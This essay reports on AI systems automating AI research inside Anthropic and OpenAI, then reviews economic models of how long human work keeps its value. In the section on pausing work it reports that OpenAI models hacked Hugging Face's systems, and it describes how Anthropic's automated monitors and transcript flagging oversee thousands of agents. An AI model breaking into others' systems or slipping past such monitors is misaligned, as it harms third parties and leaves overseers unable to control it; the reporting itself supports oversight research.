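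In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. In an earlier Anthropic survey, staff said that 27 percent of their work with Claude consisted of tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

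Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started a discussion of what the eightfold rise implies. If engineers spend half their time on code and half on other work, and every project needs the same amount of each, then even instant coding would let them finish only twice as many projects and write twice as much code. So an eightfold rise means at least one of these assumptions is wrong. AI may have sped up the other work too, engineers may have moved to projects that need more code, or each project may now contain more code. Research would be much faster under the first explanation but perhaps no faster under the last, and we can't tell which is right by counting lines of code.

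### Work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It rates research and engineering tasks on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

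Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work (AL3 or above), so it collaborated without leading on roughly two-thirds. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

At AL4, Claude "leads" only in a limited sense, because a person still chooses the task and supervises the work. That person acts as principal but is mostly no longer a partner in carrying out the task. An AL5 system would also take over part of the principal's job. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it would identify a problem, decide what work was needed, develop and test a solution, and deploy it.

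Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Small errors at the border between two levels could change the results substantially. If Claude led 20 percent of the work and collaborated on 70 percent, misclassifying one in ten of the collaborative tasks as led by Claude would raise the reported share it led to 27 percent. A constant bias of this kind is less likely to explain the whole rise since February, unless very little work had reached AL3 by then.

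In Anthropic's earlier survey, employees reported using Claude in 60 percent of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of it. The survey and the index measured different things, so their figures do not form a trend.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and, in OpenAI's words, "still set our research priorities". The company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

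Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. The figure doesn't measure how much the help mattered. A researcher may have answered a question about file access, or may have noticed that the whole experiment was pointless.

OpenAI's record of real research tasks also gives less reason to expect rapid progress than its announcement does. Naam reads the company's chart as showing a flat success rate in 2026. A laboratory could still speed up research at a flat rate by running more agents at once and keeping the best results, but somebody would have to recognise which results are best.

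### Who plans and who executes

The most detailed evidence on how people divide work with a coding agent comes from Claude Code users in general, not laboratory staff. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each as made by the person or by Claude. Planning decisions included what to do, which approach to take and when the work was finished, while execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

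On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions. Claude took about 10 actions per prompt. That fell to 8 when the person made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions, and rose to 16 when Claude made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions.

Claude also rated how much each person seemed to know about the task, based on how precise their directions were, what they asked it to check, and who corrected whom. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. A success counted as "verified" if the person achieved their goal and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests.

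| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate to expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, by people in similar occupations. Most of the benefit came from reaching intermediate expertise, and deep expertise added little more. Programming skill mattered less than knowledge of the subject. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else.

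Each prompt from an expert led to 12 actions, compared with five for novices, but most of that difference came from factors other than expertise, such as the kinds of task they chose. After adjusting for these factors, each step up the five-point scale added about 9 percent more actions, or 41 percent from bottom to top.

The results differ from those in centaur chess, where Krakowski and colleagues found that a player's chess rating hardly affected the outcome. A likely reason is that a chess engine already has an exact goal, while a coding agent needs the user to specify what the program should do. Someone who understands the problem can do this clearly and notice when the agent has solved the wrong problem.

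Claude rated users' expertise from the same transcripts it used to judge success, so a bad session may have made a user look less expert, perhaps because Claude had to keep correcting them. The researchers also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code, and they left out sessions in which Claude worked without a person, a substantial share of its use. The study shows that some people get better results from Claude than others, but it can't measure how much a person adds, because it has no results for Claude alone.

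Anthropic suggests watching whether the advantage of experts shrinks. If it does, models may be starting to supply the judgment that users now bring.

### Review and release

Once agents can write code faster than people can read it, human review limits how much of it a company can use. Anthropic says code review has already become a bottleneck. Its staff also produce more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

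People seem to correct Claude less often. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude clearly succeeded without needing correction in 76 percent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged these sessions. Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agree.

Anthropic has also automated part of the review. A Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge them. When the company tested it on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This is useful because those bugs had all got past Anthropic's existing checks. But the test did not include bugs that people had caught and Claude might have missed, so it is much stronger evidence for adding an automated reviewer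 to human review than for replacing human reviewers. When a model reviews its own code, the reviewer may also share the author's blind spots, as copies of KataGo did when they trained against one another.

Outside the laboratories, much of the extra coding has not reached users. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. If both increases applied to the same projects, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of that work may have improved the software, but there is no evidence in the download figures that users noticed.

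### How much faster the models improve

More code and more experiments matter to a laboratory mainly if its models get better sooner. Employees believe AI has sped up their own work enormously. In March 2026, 130 people from Anthropic's research teams answered a poll, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, informal polls on Slack put the average at about 12 times with the best internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

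METR considers the October answers very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into them, and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. The developers in METR's first trial had also believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

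For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured the models' progress partly with AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives some of the alternative estimates.

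| Measure at Anthropic | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| Merged code per engineer, mid-2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Employees' own estimate of their output, March 2026 | 4 times |
| Employees' own estimate of their output, October 2026 | 12 times |
| Rate of model improvement since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same rate, under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
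| The same rate, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The large figures for individual work can be compatible with the smaller ones for model improvement, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers' own work would have to speed up by much more than a factor of two for the models to improve twice as fast. The polls are too weak to confirm her estimate.

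METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the rate of improvement rose from 1 to 2 and the causes add up, AI would have contributed 0.8 of the increase and everything else 0.2.

Employees told METR that AI mostly assists them and that fully autonomous contributions play a smaller part, though that part may soon grow. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. This suggests that the acceleration in AI development so far comes more from people working faster with AI than from AI working alone.

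Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. In September 2026, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of the research pace. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and that a later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's figure was higher than the Haiku card's because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. The September estimate is now too old to count against a doubling, but it is still plausible that the true figure is well below 2.

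The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI has done best. Scores on such tasks can rise quickly while success at real research stays flat, which is how Naam reads OpenAI's chart. The two results come from different companies and use different measures, so neither refutes the other. METR adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive.

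Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

### Decisions to pause and to watch

In 2026, people inside AI companies also decided to stop some work. OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI later shelved the public release of a new model because of the results of those tests.

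As principals, the people who made these decisions needed the authority to stop the work and enough information to know when to do so. In the first case, the information came only after the models had broken into another company's systems. The second decision came before release, when withholding the model could still prevent harm to the public.

Getting that information is hard because people can read very little of what the agents do. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. That month, it blocked over 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions Anthropic analysed, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person. What people know about the agents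 therefore depends heavily on how well automated systems choose the cases.

People also decide how to divide computing power. During a sample week in July, Anthropic gave safety work about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development. Within research led by AI, safety's share was about 12 percent. Anthropic describes these as conservative estimates and notes that some safety research depends more on people's time than on computing power.

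A company can also ask for a slowdown without slowing down itself. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, while METR was still collecting the data that showed Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic said it would expect its measurements to change if companies coordinated on a slower pace.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for recognising dangerous acceleration. According to Cotra, the threshold is met when overall capabilities are improving, or expected to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. People wrote this rule and have to decide whether the evidence meets it. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR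 but did not see the redacted evidence, thinks it already has.

A similar disagreement arose over the models Anthropic had in July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thinks they may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands against its policy.

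## Economic arguments about how long human work keeps its value

In February 2026, Dario Amodei said software engineering was in a "centaur phase", like chess in the years when a player with a computer could beat any computer playing alone. According to Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley*, he thought this phase might be "very brief", perhaps a few years, before AI systems outperform the best teams led by people.

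Marmorstein (2026), in *Software's Centaur Era*, replied that software's centaur phase may be long. He opens with a satire set in 2030, when AI has replaced all knowledge work. The narrator tells an AI to keep making money, then resists suggesting a problem because any suggestion of his would lower the expected return. Centaur chess stopped being useful when players could no longer improve on the engine's moves. Amodei's forecast requires more, because software's centaur phase would end only when people, like the narrator, could no longer improve the result even by choosing the problem.

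We can't tell from chess how long such a phase lasts in other fields. It lasted well over a decade in chess but never really began in Go.

### Where the comparison with chess fails

Chess has fixed rules and one goal, so an engine can play millions of games against itself and learn from each result without a person judging who won. Some software work is similar, such as making a program faster while it still passes the same tests. In other software work, customers often don't know what they want until they see a first version, and the effects of a bad design decision may take years to appear. Machines alone are therefore likely to surpass human-machine teams at different times in different parts of the job.

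The comparison with chess also omits the cost of running the machine. A chess engine costs almost nothing to run, so a human player is useful to a human-engine team only by improving its moves. But an employer with limited machine time may hire someone who is worse than the machine at everything if that person's work frees the machine for something more valuable.

### Comparative advantage with numbers

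Suppose a company needs reports and plans, and a machine is far better than a person at producing both.

| | Reports per hour | Plans per hour | Reports given up for each plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine can make 50 plans or write 100 reports in an hour, so it gives up two reports for each plan it makes. The person gives up only half a report per plan, and therefore has a comparative advantage in plans. When the person makes two plans, the machine saves 0.04 hours, enough to write four more reports. The economist David Ricardo made the same argument about trade between countries. It implies that the person has a useful role as long as machine time is scarce.

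The argument does not guarantee a good wage. If a machine rents for $100 an hour and makes 50 plans in that time, each plan costs $2, so the company will pay a person who makes two plans an hour at most $4 an hour. If the rent falls to $50, or the machine becomes twice as fast at planning, that limit falls to $2.

Whether anyone can live on $4 an hour depends on what it buys. With machine-made reports at $1 each, $4 buys four reports or two plans. Without the machine, an hour's work would have produced one report or two plans. The worker is therefore no worse off in terms of these goods, but cheaper reports don't lower the price of housing or food.

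Comparative advantage guarantees a person a role only if hiring them costs nothing beyond the wage. If briefing the person and checking the plans cost the company $5 an hour, it would do better to use the machine for everything. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show that comparative advantage can also fail when AI carries out several consecutive steps. For example, suppose a job has three steps, and a person is best at the middle one, which takes five minutes. Someone must also spend ten minutes checking each unbroken run of AI work. If the person does the middle step, there are two runs to check, and the job takes 25 minutes of human time. If the AI does all three steps, there is only one run to check, and the job takes ten minutes.

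### The comparison with horses

Pessimists point out that horses had a comparative advantage too. After lorries and tractors arrived, a horse could still do some hauling while giving up less other work than a machine would. But for most owners the work no longer paid for the horse's feed and stabling, and the number of working horses collapsed.

One reply is that people can learn new jobs, which horses mostly couldn't. This helps only while there are jobs that machines can't learn as quickly. Another reply is that people own property and can vote, so they could receive income from the machines through shares or taxes. That is a good reason to expect people to avoid the horses' fate, but it protects their income without making their work more valuable.

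The strongest reply is that people can also trade with one another. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, imagines a group of workers who set up a zone without advanced AI. They could produce as much there as they did before it arrived. In a competitive economy, their wages outside the zone must be at least as high as what they could produce inside it. If the same holds for any representative group of workers, AI can't reduce total wages below their pre-AI level, although particular workers may lose.

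The argument assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If workers also need land and energy, they have to compete with AI companies for them. Horses faced a similar problem when owners found better uses for the land that grew their feed. Restrepo thinks AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, the combined total of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources would still rise. A worker who owns no land might not share in that gain.

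### Bottleneck tasks

So far, the machine could do every task at some cost. A task that it can't do at all may become a bottleneck, and the person who does it may earn much more than $4 an hour. In the simplest case, each unit of output needs one unit of automatable work, A, and one unit of bottleneck work, B:

output = min(A, B)

Suppose a software company has enough code for 10 releases a month, and its managers can make the decisions needed for 12. If AI gives the company enough code for 1,000 releases, it can still make only 12. More code is then worth nothing, while the decisions needed for one more release are worth nearly as much as the release itself.

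The same idea limits how much faster a process can become. If tasks that used to take a share a of the time now go s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Under Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, if 90 percent of the work becomes ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3. If that 90 percent becomes instant, the speed-up is 10, which is the most that improving the automated part can achieve.

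If each unit of output takes a tenth as much human time, sales have to grow tenfold to keep the same number of people busy. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law and the Jevons paradox in May, when he argued that the economy is good at moving work around. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist, observed that more efficient steam engines increased the total use of coal.

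Whether the paradox applies to labour depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose the human hours needed per unit and the price both fall to a tenth. If each 1 percent cut in price raises sales by about 1.5 percent, sales rise about 32-fold and total human hours roughly triple. If each cut raises sales by only 0.5 percent, sales roughly triple and total human hours fall by about two-thirds.

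High pay for bottleneck work also gives companies a strong reason to automate it. If AI makes 90 percent of a job instant, halving the time spent on the remaining tenth doubles output. Before AI, the same improvement would have cut the job's total time by only 5 percent.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied a less rigid version of this problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, plentiful machine work can partly make up for scarce human work. A simple formula with this property is

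output = 2 / (1/A + 1/B)

If machine work and human work are both 1, output is 1 and people earn half of it. If machine work rises to 9 while human work stays at 1, output rises to 1.8 and people earn 90 percent of it. Output never reaches 2, however much machine work grows. Automation in the model also moves tasks from people to machines, which lowers labour's share, and the two effects can roughly balance for a long time. This result depends mainly on the assumption that machine work is a poor substitute for the remaining human work. If it were a good substitute, cheap machines would reduce labour's share instead.

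### When every task has to go well

Quality also matters, because one badly done task can ruin the rest. The economist Michael Kremer called this the O-ring theory, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply.

Suppose a perfect product sells for $1,000 and requires two tasks. A worker has ten hours, and each hour spent on a task raises that task's quality by 0.1, up to 1. With five hours on each, the product is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $250. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality of 0.5, the worker can spend all ten hours on the other and raise its quality to 1. The product is then worth 0.5 × 1 × $1,000 = $500, although the machine does its task no better than the worker did. In EIG's *The Last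 Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling.

Many studies estimate a job's exposure to AI by adding up the tasks AI can do. Such an index would rate this job as half exposed, even though automation has doubled the value of the product and may have raised the worker's pay. Gans and Goldfarb therefore expect these indexes to overstate how many workers AI will displace. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) took their paper as a sign that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse.

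That conclusion holds only if people keep at least one essential task. Suppose a machine learns the second task too, at a quality of 0.9. The company can now make a $450 product without the worker, when before it could make none. Hiring the worker adds only $50 to the product's value, so the company will pay no more than that, even though the worker is as skilled as ever and still better than the machine at that task. Pay could therefore rise for years as AI takes over more of a job, then fall suddenly when it learns the last part.

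The remaining task may also pay badly if almost anyone can do it. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that automation raises the value of the remaining work when that work needs more expertise than the old job did, and lowers wages when it needs less. In the latter case, employment can rise even as wages fall, because more people qualify for the job. A programmer left with the hardest design decisions is better off than one left to approve routine changes.

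### An economy in which machines can do everything

Restrepo's model drops the assumption that some essential task will stay beyond machines. He assumes that researchers eventually find a way to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that computing grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, from "supplementary" work, such as arts, hospitality or design. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, and the price of that work has a limit.

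Comparative advantage might let people keep some of the bottleneck work, but Restrepo explains why machines would do it too. If only people made plans, the fixed number of plans would eventually limit the production of everything that needed them. Machines therefore have to make plans as well, even if planning is where people have the greatest comparative advantage. The cost of a machine-made plan then sets the price of a human-made one.

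In the long run, someone in bottleneck work earns

wage = A × CEU

where A is now the value of a unit of computing. CEU, the "compute-equivalent units" of a skill, is the computing needed to replace the worker in the task where replacement takes most. In the example of reports and plans, a machine-hour is worth $100 and the person saves at most 0.04 machine-hours, which gives the same $4. Supplementary work pays less than its own limit, because otherwise companies would automate it.

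Under Restrepo's assumptions, wages stay positive but stop growing with the economy. If human work is measured by the computing power needed to do it, labour's share of income can't exceed that work's share of the combined computing power of people and machines. As machines' computing power grows, labour's share approaches zero.

Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for one human brain and about 10²¹ for all the world's computers. By those estimates, eight billion brains would have 80,000 to 8 million times the computing power of the world's computers. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the stock of AI computing has doubled about every seven months since 2022. If all computing grew at that pace, it would match the computing power of all human brains in roughly 10 to 13 years. A machine may need far more or far less computing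 than a brain to do the same job, so this is not a forecast for wages.

In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that computing will keep growing so fast. Much of its past growth came from better chips, but chip improvement has slowed. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. They also cite a computer vision study that estimated human labour would stay cheaper for decades in some tasks machines can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

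How automation affects wages depends on what holds it back. In Restrepo's model, if computing is scarce, companies automate gradually and wages adjust smoothly. If computing is plentiful and companies are waiting for better algorithms, a breakthrough can cut wages suddenly, as in the example of the $500 product. Thompson and colleagues also question Restrepo's conclusion that workers as a group gain. He compares full automation with an economy that has no AI, but today's workers would start from partial automation, when some may be earning unusually high pay for tasks that AI can't do yet.

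### What human bottlenecks do to AI research

In AI research, automating one task may speed up the automation of the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this feedback is strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stay fixed. Three quantities, multiplied together, have to exceed 1:

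- **The return to research**, or how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. The researchers estimate it at about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms both roughly tripled each year.
- **The effect of better algorithms on capabilities**, at about 6.5. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points.
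- **The effect of capabilities on research**, or how much more research each additional point on that index makes possible.

Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if each point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or about 0.09 per point.

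The three quantities then multiply to about 0.56, so each improvement leads to another 56 percent as large. The whole series adds up to about 2.3 times the original improvement. The improvements then die out unless people add more researchers or computing.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and they cite another survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But they cite another estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. Putting these figures into their formula, with everything else unchanged, gives the following values.

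| Gain in research productivity | Algorithms improve 3x a year | Algorithms improve 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the bottom-right value is above 1, and it requires both higher estimates. The effect per point has probably grown as models have improved, so an average since early 2025 may understate its current size. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

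Human bottlenecks would weaken the feedback loop in which better AI models speed up the research that produces their successors. Suppose AI can speed up 80 percent of a research project, while the other 20 percent depends on a person's judgment about which results to trust and what to try next. By Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of the automated part makes the whole project 67 percent faster. Once the automated part is 16 times as fast, the whole project is four times as fast, and another doubling adds only 11 percent. Each improvement in the models then speeds up research on the next generation by less, unless AI also takes over some of the remaining 20 percent.

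The same bottleneck makes human researchers' judgment more valuable. If AI research has slowed because agents have to wait for human decisions, a person who makes good ones can raise the output of thousands of agents. If progress instead keeps accelerating without more people, human researchers have probably stopped being essential to it. AI research is therefore unlikely to keep accelerating rapidly for long while it still needs human researchers. Shortages of computing power or data could also slow progress, but they wouldn't make researchers' judgment more valuable in the same way.

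Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low-hanging ones. People would then spend their time on the ideas that are harder to reach. METR's interviews with contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun show why those ideas take so long to find. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder.

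AI progress may also come in spurts. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed, and AI then has to find improvements elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI is more likely to accelerate first at narrow, easily checked work, such as optimising code, than at the broad range of work that the economy needs. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

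### Work that people want a person to do

Some work might keep its value even if machines could do it perfectly, because buyers care who does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose audiences pay to see their struggle and achievement, as they do in human chess. Computing cannot produce a human victory, which challenges Restrepo's assumption that machines can replace every kind of work.

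Restrepo answers that a large enough advantage in quality can overcome the preference for people. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human one. He also doubts that parents would refuse a sick child better treatment because it lacked a human touch. His argument is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but much less so for sport.

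The size of the demand for human-made services matters more than its existence. If machines make the economy 100 times as large and people spend 2 percent of their income on these services, that spending would equal twice today's entire economy. It could support wages far above today's, even if labour's share of income had fallen to 2 percent. If people instead kept spending the same amount as now while their incomes rose, labour's share would shrink towards zero.

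There is some evidence that spending on such services could keep up. Thompson and colleagues cite research showing that richer consumers spend more of their income on health care, education and entertainment. But buyers have rarely been able to choose an equally good machine for these services, so this spending doesn't show how much they pay specifically to have a person do the work. A patient may pay a doctor for a correct diagnosis, for example, and not care whether a person or a machine makes it.

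Economists disagree about how the two effects balance. On the podcast *Justified Posteriors*, two economists discussed Restrepo's paper and concluded that work requiring a human presence would probably keep labour's share above zero for centuries. One put the chance that real wages will be higher a century after machines can do all work at 71 percent, up from 70 percent before he read the paper, while the other declined to guess.

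Researchers could directly measure the extra value people place on human work by comparing what they pay for the same service from a person and from a machine, when they know which is which and the quality is equal. No such estimate appears to exist for the whole economy. Even a large total might support few jobs if most of the money went to champions, whom millions can watch at once, rather than to nurses or teachers, who can look after only a few people at a time.
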